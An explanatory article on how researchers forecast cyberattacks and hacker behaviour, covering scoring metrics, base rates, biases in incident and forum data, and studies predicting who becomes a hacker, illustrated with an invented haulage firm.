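# Predicting hacker behaviour: the models, the evidence and the limits

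## What does it mean to predict what hackers will do?

Predicting hacker behaviour means estimating what people who break into or disrupt computers without permission will do. Police forces, insurers, security companies and intelligence agencies all attempt it. A police force may want to steer a teenager away from crime, an insurer wants to set a premium, and a company's security staff want to know which software to repair first. A method that works for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

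*Survey of Attack Projection, Prediction, and Forecasting in Cyber Security* (Husák, Komárková and colleagues, 2019) traces research on predicting attacks to 2001, when two researchers proposed that software able to recognise an attacker's plan should also project its next steps. Working methods appeared around 2003. Later researchers moved on to predicting attacks that had not yet begun and the general level of threat facing a network.

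### What people try to predict

Take an invented haulage company, Calder Freight, with 600 employees, a booking website and a good deal of elderly software.

A seventeen-year-old in Calder's home town spends his evenings on message boards where people trade stolen passwords. Predicting whether he will go on to serious offences, perhaps against the local haulage firm, is a forecast about a person. Calder's security manager is worried about how many emails carrying malicious software will arrive next week, and whether the number is rising. Predicting that is a forecast of timing and volume, which doesn't identify who will send them.

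Calder's insurer asks whether Calder, rather than the haulier across the road, will suffer an incident in the next 30 days, an incident being an attack that somebody notices and records. The technicians ask about vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that an attacker can use. Calder's systems have hundreds of published ones, the technicians can repair perhaps a few dozen this month, and they would like to know which ones attackers will actually use. (Public forecasts of this kind usually concern use anywhere in the world, so Calder still has to work out its own exposure.)

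Suppose next that an intruder already controls a dispatcher's laptop. The question is then whether he will go for the payroll server or the backups. A transport minister, by contrast, wants to know whether a cyberattack will halt freight across the country before the end of the year. Such events are so rare that there are few past cases to count.

Husák and colleagues sort the technical literature into four tasks: predicting an attacker's next move; the attacker's ultimate goal; the type, time and place of coming attacks; and how the overall security situation will evolve. None of these covers predicting who will become a hacker.

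Even within one task, people mean different things by prediction. A NATO research group that worked on the subject from 2015 to 2019 used the word only for naming the next event outright, and found almost no research that managed it. The group did think it was possible to estimate how likely each of a fixed set of next moves is (McCallam, Braun and colleagues, *Final Report and Recommendations*, 2021). For Calder's intruder, the estimate might be 60% payroll, 30% backups and 10% something else. This is a much weaker claim than "he will go for payroll", but the night shift could still use it to decide where to look.

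### Forecasting and detecting

Calder's monitoring software raises an alarm because the dispatcher's account is copying the whole customer database. This is detection, since the attack is already happening when the software recognises it. A forecast would have come earlier, such as an estimate on the first of the month that Calder had an 8% chance of suffering an incident within 30 days.

Detection and prediction overlap because attacks take time. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting programme on this premise. According to its programme page, *Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE)*, defenders usually detect an attack in its later phases, but signs of reconnaissance, planning or delivery may allow a warning before the worst damage. Guessing an intruder's next move involves both, because defenders must detect the first steps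 to forecast the rest.

A usable forecast has to define what counts as being right. *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (Fesenko, Harel and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear definition. At a time *t*, the model takes in public information about an organisation and returns a risk score between 0 and 1. The event has occurred if somebody reports an incident at that organisation between *t* and *t* + 30 days, so an attack that nobody discloses does not count. The user picks a threshold that suits their tolerance for risk, and the model issues a warning for every organisation that scores above it.

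### How to score a forecast

Suppose a trade association runs such a model on 100 haulage firms, and the model flags 12 of them. During the month, 10 of the 100 firms suffer an incident, and 6 of those 10 had been flagged.

Precision is the share of warnings that came true, here 6 out of 12, or 50%. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of incidents that the model warned of, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. It is easy to raise either one alone. Flagging all 100 firms, for example, would give perfect recall. The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean, 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.55. The false positive rate is the share of firms without an incident that the model wrongly flagged, here 6 out of 90, or 6.7%.

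Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, is the worst measure to use here, though it is the one people choose first. The model was right about 90 firms out of 100, but a model that never warned anybody would have been too. The same problem occurs with real data. Peters and Eian (2026), in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, forecast week by week which of 110,924 computers at 23 organisations would be involved in a security incident. Their accuracy averaged 99.87%, but only 0.134% of the machine-weeks in their data contained an incident, so a program that never predicted one would have done about as well.

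Unlike these figures, the AUC does not depend on where the user sets the threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen case where the event occurred above a randomly chosen case where it did not. The trade association can form 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs, and if the attacked firm has the higher score in 720 of them, the AUC is 0.80, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A related measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) points out that a model with no skill would score the base rate, the frequency of the event in the whole population. For rare events, this measure is a much harsher test than AUC. Peters and Eian's model had an excellent average AUC of 0.90 and a precision-recall area of 0.23. The second score is still far better than chance,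 but anyone acting on the model's warnings would get many false alarms.

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen. If it gives 20 firms a 10% risk each, about two of them should suffer an incident. One common check is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), which also reflects how well the model separates risky cases from safe ones. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, report a Brier score of 0.0162 for the third version of EPSS, a free public system that estimates the chance that attackers will use each published vulnerability within 30 days. They call this very low, but low scores are easy to get when events are rare. Attackers used roughly 4% of the vulnerabilities in the test month, so giving every vulnerability a 4% chance would have scored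 about 0.04. The model's score was some 60% lower than that, which is a good result but less impressive than 0.0162 alone suggests.

Good calibration for each machine or firm does not guarantee a good forecast of the total. Peters and Eian's probabilities were well calibrated on average, but incidents come in clusters, so the weekly totals varied far more than they would if incidents on different machines were independent.

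Lead time is the time between a warning and the event it warns of. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) measured lead times for public sources of warning. Alerts from US-CERT, the American government's cyber emergency team, covered 27.8% of the attacks studied, with a median lead of 32 days. VirusTotal, a service where people submit suspicious files, covered 11.1%, typically on the day of the attack.

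A model has to beat a baseline, a simple forecast that anyone could make, such as repeating last month's average. *DARKMENTION* (2018), which describes a deployed warning system, compares its results with a baseline that draws each day's number of warnings from past frequencies. On a July 2017 test with 24 recorded events, the system had an F1 score of 0.357 and the baseline 0.271. The system scored higher because it caught more events, although the baseline issued fewer warnings and a larger share of them were right.

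### Why most warnings of a rare event are false

One in ten of the haulage firms had an incident. A more realistic population would be 10,000 organisations, of which 0.5% have an incident in a given month. The model has 70% recall and a 20% false positive rate, which generally requires an AUC a little above 0.8. Fesenko and colleagues' best model reached 0.813.

Of 10,000 organisations, 50 will suffer an incident. The model flags 70% of those 50, which is 35, and 20% of the other 9,950, which is 1,990.

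| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 35 | 1,990 | 2,025 |
| Not warned | 15 | 7,960 | 7,975 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Precision is 35 ÷ 2,025, or about 1.7%. If Calder receives a warning, the chance that it will have an incident this month is roughly one in 58. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

precision = (*b* × *r*) ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

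Lowering the false positive rate would improve precision far more than raising recall. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only to 2.5%, while cutting the false positive rate from 20% to 1%, with recall still at 70%, would increase it to 26%. For half of the warnings to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.35%.

Axelsson (2000) brought the argument into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine. His numbers were assumptions, but the same arithmetic applies to any others. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy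 Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complained that the field still had no clear idea of how low the false alarm rate must be.

Published precision figures therefore depend on the mix of attacks and quiet cases in the test data. In the study of public warning sources, one class of sources had a precision of 91.3%, with correct warnings for 42 attacks and false warnings in 4 quiet cases. The percentages given imply that the collection held 54 attacks and only 12 quiet cases, so these sources gave false warnings in a third of the quiet cases. With the same hit and false alarm rates in a population where 0.5% suffer an attack, their precision would be about 1.2%. The study presents the 91.3% as a result for its own collection, but a reader who expected that precision in general use would be badly wrong. AUC avoids this problem because it compares pairs of victims and non-victims.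 Fesenko and colleagues could therefore report a meaningful AUC from a sample in which 42% of the records were victims, but the precision measured on that sample would not apply in the real world.

### When a weak forecast is worth having

A precision of 1.7% is low, but it is about three and a half times the base rate. Whether that helps depends on what people do in response to the warning.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a warned organisation spends $1,000 testing its backups and installing overdue updates, that this check prevents half of the incidents that would have occurred, and that an incident costs $200,000. Without a forecast, the check saves an average organisation 0.5% × 50% × $200,000 = $500, which is less than it costs. For a warned organisation, it saves about $1,730, which is more than it costs. The 2,025 checks cost about $2 million and prevent about $3.5 million of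 losses, even though 1,990 of them go to organisations that would not have had an incident anyway.

The calculation changes if a skilled person has to check each warning. Axelsson, drawing on studies of operators in power stations and similar plants, thought most people would lose all faith in an alarm well before half of its alerts were false. An analyst at Calder who has investigated 57 false warnings is unlikely to check the 58th carefully.

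The same model would be a much weaker basis for accusations. Applied to 10,000 teenagers, 50 of whom will commit a serious hacking offence, it would flag 2,025, of whom 1,990 would be innocent. A police force could perhaps justify inviting all 2,025 to a free course on legal security work, but it could not justify searching their bedrooms, even with the model's good AUC.

### What the models take for granted

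Most forecasting models rely on the future resembling the past. A model learns which conditions came before earlier attacks and looks for the same conditions now. When the pattern changes, which researchers call concept drift, the forecasts get worse, sometimes abruptly. Peters and Eian's model ranked and calibrated markedly worse in one week of its test periods, and they suspect a temporary shift in attackers' behaviour, in the organisations' systems or in security procedures. Researchers can test whether the past is a good guide by training a model only on earlier data and scoring it only on later events. But *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading conferences and found that 73% had, at least in part, trained models on information that would not have been available in practice, such as data from the future.

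Models also assume that the recorded attacks represent all attacks, although victims don't always report attacks and sensors miss some. This assumption is harder to check because the same records are used to train and test the model. If hauliers in one country never report incidents, a model will learn to predict that they are safe, and those predictions will be scored as correct. Arp and colleagues found at least partly unrepresentative data in 90% of the papers they reviewed.

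The remaining assumption is that attackers do not react to the forecast. If every defender fixed only the vulnerabilities with high EPSS scores, attackers would have a reason to turn to the low-scoring ones. Jacobs and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023 but knew of no evidence that it had happened.

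## What data do the models learn from, and what is missing from it?

Nobody has a complete list of attacks for a model to learn from. Researchers instead use records that journalists make for news stories, companies make to comply with disclosure laws, and insurers make to settle claims. Each of these records leaves out certain attacks and attackers, and the gaps can make a model look better or worse than it is.

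### Public incident databases

The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database is a widely used record of attacks on organisations. Researchers often call it CISSM, after the Maryland centre that created it. It covers attacks since 2014 and contained 16,729 events by March 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *GoTech Launches Cyber Events Database 2.0 Web Platform*. Software searches news sites, security blogs and the sites where criminals post stolen data, and a researcher then reviews what it finds. To be included, an attack must have had a visible effect and an identifiable victim, according to Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn's *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0*. The researchers also record the victim's industry and country and the attacker's type and probable motive. Criminals carried out 74.5% of the recorded attacks from 2014 to 2025, and hacktivists,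 who attack for a political cause, carried out 13.2%.

The first condition excludes failed attacks. Suppose a model warns that Calder Freight will be attacked this month, and a week later Calder's email filter stops an attack. The database has no record of the attempt, so the warning counts as a false alarm. Measured precision therefore understates how well the model predicts attempted attacks.

The names of attackers are less reliable than the names of victims. According to the *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (Harry, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), the Maryland staff copy attackers' names from the source article without checking them independently. Public knowledge of who attacks whom relies heavily on security companies, which concentrate on a subset of the threats, according to research reported by Cybersecurity Dive. A model that forecasts which group will attack next learns from these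 attributions, and researchers then test it on more of them, so consistent mistakes in the attributions would raise its measured accuracy.

The Maryland team has also changed how it finds attacks. In January 2025 it added GDELT, a project that monitors news in more than 65 languages. The American share of recorded attacks was 48.8% in the data for 2014 to 2024 and 36.9% in the data from 2025 onward, and Harry and colleagues think better coverage of other countries is the likely reason. If a model were trained on the earlier years and tested on 2025, the mix of victims would differ even if hackers had not changed their behaviour. The model's measured accuracy would probably fall, and this could be mistaken for a change in behaviour. The database records which method found each event, so researchers can allow for the new method.

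The Maryland database is far from complete, even for attacks that became public. World Bank researchers combined it with an AI-assisted search of millions of articles and counted over 30,000 publicly disclosed incidents between 2014 and 2023, nearly twice as many as the database holds for a longer period.

### How a wrong date turns news into a forecast

When the Maryland researchers can't find out when an attack happened, they enter the article's publication date. If they know only the month, they enter its first day. Both rules are reasonable for counting attacks by year, but they cause problems for a model that forecasts 30 days ahead.

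Fesenko and colleagues, who trained their model on this database, tried to correct its dates using a second public collection, the Cyber Security Incident Database (CSIDB). Where records in the two collections cited the same article but gave different dates, they used the CSIDB date, which was usually earlier. This changed 4,700 dates (29.8%) by a median of 25 days. They then checked 48 records by hand against the articles and found that 37 dates (77.1%) were right before the correction and 44 (91.7%) after it. With so small a sample, the true share after the correction could be anywhere from about 80% to 97%.

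Suppose intruders take Calder's customer data on 3 March. On 10 March the local newspaper reports that Calder's booking site is down and that the police are involved. A trade magazine publishes the full story on 28 March. If the database records 28 March as the date of the attack, the newspaper report appears to come before the attack.

Suppose an attack on 3 March is recorded as happening on 28 March, and a researcher wants to test whether a model could have predicted it. Following the procedure of Fesenko and colleagues, he picks a random day in the 30 days before the recorded date and gives the model only the news published up to then. If he picks 20 March, the model reads the local newspaper's report of the attack, returns a high risk score and is credited with predicting an attack that happened 17 days earlier. Of the 30 days he might pick, 25 fall on or after the day of the real attack,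 so this happens about five times in six. The leak raises measured accuracy, but the model loses that advantage when it is used on current news.

Fesenko and colleagues cite the 25-day median as a reason to forecast at least 30 days ahead. A 30-day window offers little protection if the date is still wrong. A one-year window offers more, because only 25 of its 365 days, or 7%, would fall after the attack.

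Dates set to the first of the month have the opposite effect and tend to lower measured accuracy. If an attack on 20 March is recorded as 1 March, the researcher may ask the model on 5 February whether an attack is coming within 30 days and count "yes" as correct. The attack was 43 days away, so its warning signs may not have existed yet. These dates would also distort a model of daily totals by creating a false spike in attacks on the first of every month.

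### Attacks that nobody reports

Britain requires operators of essential services, such as hospitals, water companies and railways, to report serious disruptions to their regulators. For *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, Ali and Hicks (2026) sent 22 freedom of information requests and found that 30 of the reports made in 2024 concerned cybersecurity. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British signals intelligence agency, recorded 89 incidents that it rated significant or highly significant in the year to August 2024. Ali and Hicks conclude that the rules may miss around two thirds of such incidents.

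The comparison is rough. The two periods only partly overlap, and the centre also deals with organisations that the reporting rules don't apply to, which would exaggerate the gap. But five of the 30 reports came from Scottish health boards affected by a single breach at a supplier, so the reports cover fewer than 30 separate incidents. Ali and Hicks suspect the real gap is larger, since the centre's count rose from 89 to 204 the following year.

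Even reported incidents may lack the details a model needs. England's health department knew that five of its incidents involved ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but it had no record of how the attackers got in.

These were reports to regulators, and far fewer incidents become public. Ali and Hicks cite an earlier estimate that about 3% of incidents do, and that the share depends on the victim's revenue, its industry and the type of incident.

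Stock market rules don't get every attack reported either. In *On Gaps in Enterprise Cyber Attack Reporting*, Hajizada and Moore searched a volunteer project's log of news reports from 2017 to 2022 and found 110 attacks on companies listed in the United States. The companies mentioned only 46 of them in their annual filings. Hajizada and Moore also searched the filings of 1,300 randomly chosen companies and found 20 attacks. The news log had 11 for the same companies, and only 5 attacks appeared in both.

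That overlap allows a rough estimate of the total, using the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. The filings contained 5 of the 11 attacks known from the news, or about 45%. If they contained the same share of all attacks, the 20 attacks in the filings would imply a total of about 44 (20 ÷ 0.45). The two sources together revealed 26. The method assumes that an attack's chance of appearing in one source doesn't depend on whether it appears in the other. But a spectacular attack is likely to appear in both, so the true total is probably higher. The estimate also excludes attacks that the companies never noticed.

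Police and insurers receive some reports that never reach the press, but only when victims come forward. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary of a British government survey, DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 40% of businesses reported their most disruptive breach to someone outside the business. Only some of those reports can have gone to the police.

Insurers have a stronger motive to keep good records, since they pay for mistakes. They also know which clients did not make a claim, which a public database can't show. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study* covers 10,402 claims, with ransomware the most common cause at 26%. In 75% of the claims, the type of data involved is listed as "other" or "unknown". Claims data also leaves out firms without a policy. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) treats insured losses as a minimum estimate of the true cost,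 because deductibles and payout limits affect the figures. The CAUSE programme used another private source, the logs of participating companies.

### Which victims are missing

Fesenko and colleagues expect unreported incidents to make their model's recall look too low and its false positive rate too high. They are right about the false positive rate, because a correct warning of an unreported attack counts as a false positive, but the effect on recall depends on which victims are missing from the data.

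Random under-reporting makes a model look worse than it is, mainly by lowering its measured precision. In the previous section's example, the model had 70% recall and a 20% false positive rate across 10,000 organisations. If 150 of them suffer an incident, the model flags 105 of the victims and 1,970 of the others, so its true precision is 5.1%. If the database contains only a random 50 of the victims, a researcher who relies on it sees 35 of the 105 hits and measures a precision of 1.7%. Measured recall is still 70%, because the recorded victims are a random sample of all victims.

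Under-reporting isn't random, though. Cyentia's *IRIS 2025* (2025), an analysis of security incidents, found that most occurred at smaller businesses, but the rate per company was 620 times higher among the largest corporations. Large companies are attractive targets, but they also get more press attention and have more legal duties to disclose incidents, and it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to each.

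Suppose, then, that the 10,000 organisations consist of 1,000 large ones and 9,000 small ones. Attackers hit 50 large and 100 small ones. The press reports all 50 attacks on large organisations and only 10 of the others. A crude model that flags every large organisation and no small one would get these scores:

| | Measured against the database | Measured against all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 83% | 33% |
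| False positive rate | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.62 |

The model looks excellent because it predicts which attacks will make the news. More test data from the same database wouldn't reveal the problem.

This is a real danger for models that read the news, because the press then supplies both the models' inputs and the record of who was attacked. Fesenko and colleagues search for relevant articles using six questions, one of which is whether the organisation has recently had significant public attention. As a precaution, their comparison group includes organisations that suffered an incident at some other time, at least a year away, so fame alone can't completely separate the two groups.

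They also found that when they took the comparison organisations straight from the registries of internet addresses, a simple program could tell victims from non-victims by the words in their names. They therefore gave priority to registry organisations that the program had wrongly classified as victims. Even so, a "non-victim" in such a study is an organisation with no known incident, and it may have had incidents that are not known.

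### Underground forums

Forecasts about hackers themselves often draw on underground forums, where people discuss and trade hacking tools and stolen data. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre keeps an archive of these forums called CrimeBB. In *Can We Unmask the Underground?*, Amadou, Fouad and Motii (2026) report that it holds about 110 million posts by 6 million members of 36 forums. HackForums, an English-language forum, accounts for 42.5 million of those posts (39%), so a model trained on the whole archive gets much of its data from one forum.

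An archive of public posts also contains little about people who post rarely, and nothing that members tell each other in private. A leak from the forum nulled.io shows some of what is missing, because the leaked files included private messages. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) analyses the files for January 2015 to May 2016. Nearly 600,000 accounts joined in that time, but only about 300,000 ever posted in public and 33,127 started a discussion. In 2015, 23,968 members wrote private messages, and almost half of them started no discussion that year.

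Among users who started discussions, about two thirds never openly disclosed a crime in their opening posts. Presumably some had committed none and others were careful. Hoheisel and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an AI model, to sort the posts into benign, grey and criminal, and its labels matched the human researchers' labels on 83% of a 100-post sample. If its errors are random, they will lower the measured accuracy of any forecast that uses these labels as ground truth.

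The effect of hackers' silence on a forum depends on what a study tries to forecast. A study that forecasts real attacks counts those planned in private as misses. But in a study that forecasts which members will become prominent on the forum, silent members are missing from both the training data and the outcomes used to test the model, so the model can score well without learning anything about them.

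Forums also close or become invitation-only. BreachForums, which the archive covers from March 2022, succeeded an earlier forum called RaidForums. In the data, a veteran who moved from one to the other under a new name looks like one person who quit and another who just started. Most members of any forum soon stop posting, so a model that predicts nearly everyone will stop is usually right. When a forum closes, that prediction is also counted as correct for members who have only moved elsewhere.

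### Honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks vulnerable and has no legitimate users, so almost any connection to it is suspicious. Security companies, universities and volunteers run honeypots and record the time and source address of each connection, the passwords tried, the commands typed and any files left behind.

Honeypots avoid several of the problems above because they record exact times, include failed attempts and don't rely on victims to report attacks. The commands they record come from real intruders, whereas some popular research datasets, such as Canada's CIC-IDS2017, come from simulated attacks.

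However, most visitors to honeypots are automated programs that try every address on the internet. An attacker who has chosen Calder because he thinks it will pay has no reason to visit a decoy. Honeypots also miss invoice fraud, because they have no accounts staff to deceive. Experienced intruders may recognise a honeypot and leave. The address a visit comes from often belongs to another victim whose computer the attacker has taken over, so it is poor evidence of who or where the attacker is.

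Automated scanning tends to continue from one day to the next, so its volume is easier to forecast than the volume of targeted attacks. Honeypots record mostly automated scanning, so a model tested only on their data will usually seem more accurate than it would be at forecasting the most damaging attacks. Much of the evidence about which vulnerabilities attackers use comes from security companies' sensors on real networks. These sensors record attacks on real targets, but only on those companies' customers.

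### Hackers who were caught

Police files and court judgments are almost the only records that link an attack to a named person and give that person's age, education and family. Researchers can also build such records from public sources. *Explaining the Methodology of the Extremist Cybercrime Database (ECCD)* (Chermak, Freilich and colleagues) describes a collection of ideologically motivated cyberattacks on American targets between 1998 and 2018, with separate codebooks for the scheme, the offender and the target. But details about an offender are available only if someone identified that person.

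Suppose there are 1,000 serious hackers, of whom 200 are careless and boast online and 800 are discreet. If the police catch 10% of the careless hackers and 1% of the discreet ones, their files will contain 20 careless hackers and 8 discreet ones. Only 20% of all the hackers boast, compared with 71% of those in the files. A model that compares these 28 with ordinary people will overestimate how strongly boasting indicates a serious hacker, because the hackers who boast are more likely to be caught.

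Testing the model on other convicted hackers won't expose the mistake, because the police found them the same way as the hackers in the training data. The measured recall will overstate how well the model detects hackers in general, and nobody can say by how much without a sample of hackers who weren't caught. If the police then use the model to decide whom to investigate, they will catch more boasters, and the next set of files will seem to confirm it.

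## Can anyone predict who will become a serious hacker?

Criminologists have used questionnaires and crime registers to study whether someone like the seventeen-year-old in Calder's home town will ever break the law online. The researchers who study whether he will then go on to sell malicious software or attack companies are mostly computer scientists, and they use posts on underground forums. Researchers in both fields often start with people who are known or believed to have offended and look for what set them apart, whereas a forecast has to start with people's characteristics and estimate who will go on to offend.

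### Who starts

Criminologists first tried to explain hacking with the theories they already had for burglary and assault. Self-control theory holds that people who act on impulse and give little thought to consequences are more likely to offend. Social learning theory holds that people learn crime, including the techniques and the excuses, from those around them. Surveys of teenagers have tended to support both theories, since those who admit to getting into other people's accounts or files usually score lower on self-control and report more friends who do the same.

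These surveys are hard to use for prediction. Researchers often ask about friends and hacking in the same questionnaire, so the teenagers may have made those friends after they started hacking. The acts they admit to can also be as minor as guessing a classmate's password, which is weak evidence that someone will later break into a haulage company's network.

Dutch registers provide firmer data on more serious cases. *Cyber-Offending and Traditional Offending over the Life-Course* (Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and colleagues, 2018) follows all 870 adults in the Netherlands whom the police had suspected of a cybercrime at least once, and compares them with about 1.14 million suspects in other crimes. The records run from 2000 to 2012 and show when each person lived alone, worked or studied.

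Marleen Weulen Kranenbarg summarised the results for CEP, the European probation organisation. The study compared each person's years of living alone with the same person's years of living with a family, so traits that stay the same throughout life cannot explain the difference. People were less likely to commit cybercrime while living with a family, and the difference was larger than for other crimes. Having a job or being in education made no statistically significant difference to cybercrime. This may be because a job in IT provides access and skills as well as a reason to behave, or because 870 suspects are too few to detect a modest effect.

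This design is good at showing when people offend, but everyone in it had become a suspect at some point. It therefore can't separate future suspects from everybody else, and since it covers only adults, the seventeen-year-old would not be in it. The Netherlands had around 13 million adults at the time, so roughly one in 15,000 became a cybercrime suspect in those 13 years. Even a circumstance that made this five times likelier would leave the chance at one in 3,000. (Many hackers never come to police attention, so the true rate is higher.)

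Friends are also a weaker clue than the surveys suggest. In *Do cyber-birds flock together?*, Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and Van Gelder compared 344 Dutch offenders with the 1,131 people who mattered most to them. Offenders and their contacts were less alike in cybercrime than in traditional crime. Close friends are a fairly good guide to a burglar's behaviour, but a hacker may learn from people he has never met, and his best friend may not know that he hacks.

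Being a victim of cybercrime is also correlated with committing it. Weulen Kranenbarg, Holt and van Gelder (2019), in *Offending and Victimization in the Digital Age*, studied 535 Dutch people from a high-risk group of cyber-offenders and traditional offenders, and found considerable overlap between cybercrime offenders and victims. In the general population, a victim is still unlikely to be an offender, because victims far outnumber hackers.

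### Why a real difference between groups says little about one person

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 10,000 teenagers will become hackers, and that these 100 score half a standard deviation lower on self-control than the rest. Researchers who tested all 10,000 would find a gap about five times its standard error, so they could be almost certain that it was real.

But the two groups' scores overlap heavily. A future hacker would score lower than another teenager only about 64% of the time (an AUC of 0.64). If the school flagged everyone below a cut-off that catches 5% of the other teenagers, it would flag about 13 of the 100 future hackers and 495 of the others. The flagged teenagers would be two and a half times as likely as average to become hackers, but 97% of them would never hack anything.

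Adding correlates improves prediction if each one brings new information, but they often overlap. For example, impulsive teenagers may also choose impulsive friends. A weak correlate can still help decide where to send a speaker on computer law, because a school or website that attracts many at-risk teenagers is a sensible place to start even if nobody can tell which individuals are at risk.

Studies of people already involved in cybercrime can't show on their own which early experiences predict it. SecureWorld (2019), a trade news site, reported research finding that 82% of young people recruited by online criminals had developed their skills through gaming. Without a comparison with other teenagers, that figure can't show whether gamers are more likely to be recruited. If 82% of other teenagers also play, knowing that a teenager plays games doesn't help predict recruitment. *Characterizing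 Eve* (Pastrana, Hutchings and colleagues, 2018) recounts earlier interviews and surveys with people who ran booters, services that knock a website or a rival player offline for a fee. Most had started as customers and had met booters through gaming and hacker communities. The research did not include interviews with customers who lost interest and stopped, so it can't show how likely customers are to go on to run booters.

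### Hacker types

Popular accounts often sort hackers into types, as do some academic ones. In *From playing games to committing crimes*, Hughes, Collier and Hutchings review earlier research and mention one scheme that sorts hackers by aim, such as profit, revenge or recreation, and another that sorts them by knowledge, from learners to gurus.

These schemes classify people who are already hackers, so they cannot predict who will become one. They could still predict what a known hacker will do next. To test that, researchers would assign types to a new group of hackers, write down what each type should do, and check later. Hughes and colleagues describe no such test. They value the types because a teenager who wants money may need different help from one who wants revenge. A personality profile drawn from convicted hackers is also biased towards those who get caught.

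### Do forum members escalate step by step?

Hoheisel and colleagues followed the opening posts of members of the hacking forum nulled.io to see whether the members moved from harmless topics towards crime. They sorted those who had started discussions into a group of 30,242, who were mostly active for a week or two, and a busier group of 2,885.

They then used a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current one, to calculate how often a post at one level was followed by a post at another. In the large group, 42% began with a benign post. The busy members most often began with a grey post, one that might or might not serve a crime. Members tended to stay at the same level, and when they moved, it was usually by one level. Among busy members, a grey post was followed by another grey post 60% of the time.

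Some of this apparent gradual escalation may come from the labelling. When the AI model that sorted the posts made a mistake, it was usually out by one level, so a member who always wrote the same sort of post would sometimes appear to move up a level and then back down. The Markov chain also uses only the latest post, so a newcomer's first grey post and a veteran's hundredth give the same probabilities for the next post. Hoheisel and colleagues suggest predictive modelling as a next step and don't claim to have done it.

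The results from Hoheisel and colleagues do show why a criminal post is a poor warning sign on such a forum. If police treated these posts as a sign that their writers would become serious hackers, they would have to investigate more than 12,000 accounts from one website, over a third of those that started a discussion. They would also be judging people only by what they wrote, because the researchers had no record of what members did away from the forum.

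### Picking out "key actors"

Pastrana and colleagues tried to narrow the search for serious hackers on HackForums. They began with a list of 130 members linked to cybercrime, whom they called key actors. They found 49 names in media reports, police announcements, and forum and blog posts about arrests or prosecutions, and Flashpoint, a security company, supplied another 9. They then read the posts of the members these people dealt with most, and added 22 who seemed to be involved in similar activities. The other 50 had offered tools for attacking computers or networks, many of them remote access trojans, which let someone control a victim's computer. The researchers found accounts for 113 of the 130.

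Only 49 of the names, 38% of the list, come from reports of arrests and prosecutions. The researchers or a company judged that the others belonged on it.

The researchers calculated how long each of the 245,636 accounts with more than five posts had been active, how much the member posted in each part of the forum, what other members thought of them, and how much attention they got. They measured attention with the h-index, which they borrowed from academia. A member has an h-index of 10 if ten of their discussions each drew at least ten replies. The researchers used logistic regression, which finds the combination of measures that best separates two groups and gives each account a probability of belonging to one of them.

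The h-index was the strongest predictor of being a key actor. Each extra point multiplied the odds by 1.195, so ten extra points multiplied them by about six. Posts in the hacking and market sections raised the odds slightly. Posts about games lowered them, which does not fit well with the idea that gaming is a path into crime. However, key actors posted more about games in their early days on the forum than later.

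Hughes and colleagues adapted the method to MPGH, a forum where people trade ways of cheating in online games. They knew of no police action against its members, so they chose 84 key actors by hand. Some had released tools for stealing software or breaking into accounts, four had advertised booters, and 17 had published ways around anti-cheat systems, which may not be illegal at all. The regressions gave these results:

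| | Pastrana and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the regression | 245,631 | 83,942 |
| Key actors among them | 108 | 84 |
| Key actors the model found | 12 (11.1%) | 26 (31.0%) |
| Others wrongly flagged | about 12 at most | about 4 to 12 |

(The last row is worked out from the published error rates of 0.00% and 0.01%, which are rounded.)

At least half of the accounts the model flagged belonged to key actors, which looks impressive at first because only about one HackForums account in 2,300 did. But the model missed 89% of the key actors. Before running it, the researchers removed five accounts that had an undue influence on the result. The number of key actors fell from 113 to 108, so all five must have been key actors.

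Pastrana and colleagues also report that their model accounts for 34.1% of the variance. This figure is rescaled so that a model with the best possible fit would score 100%, and it does not mean that forum behaviour explains a third of what makes someone a key actor. Without the rescaling, their published figures give 0.3%. Hughes and colleagues report both versions for their own model, 0.7% without rescaling and 43.8% with it. Neither version measures the share of key actors that a model can find.

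### Why these results are not yet forecasts

Both regressions were scored on the same accounts they were fitted to, and models nearly always do better on cases they were fitted to than on new ones. The larger problem is that the measures cover a member's whole stay on the forum. Suppose a member of HackForums releases a trojan in his third year and hundreds of people reply. His h-index jumps, and the model then counts the higher score as evidence that he is the kind of person who releases trojans. A forecast would have to use only what was visible by, say, the end of his first year.

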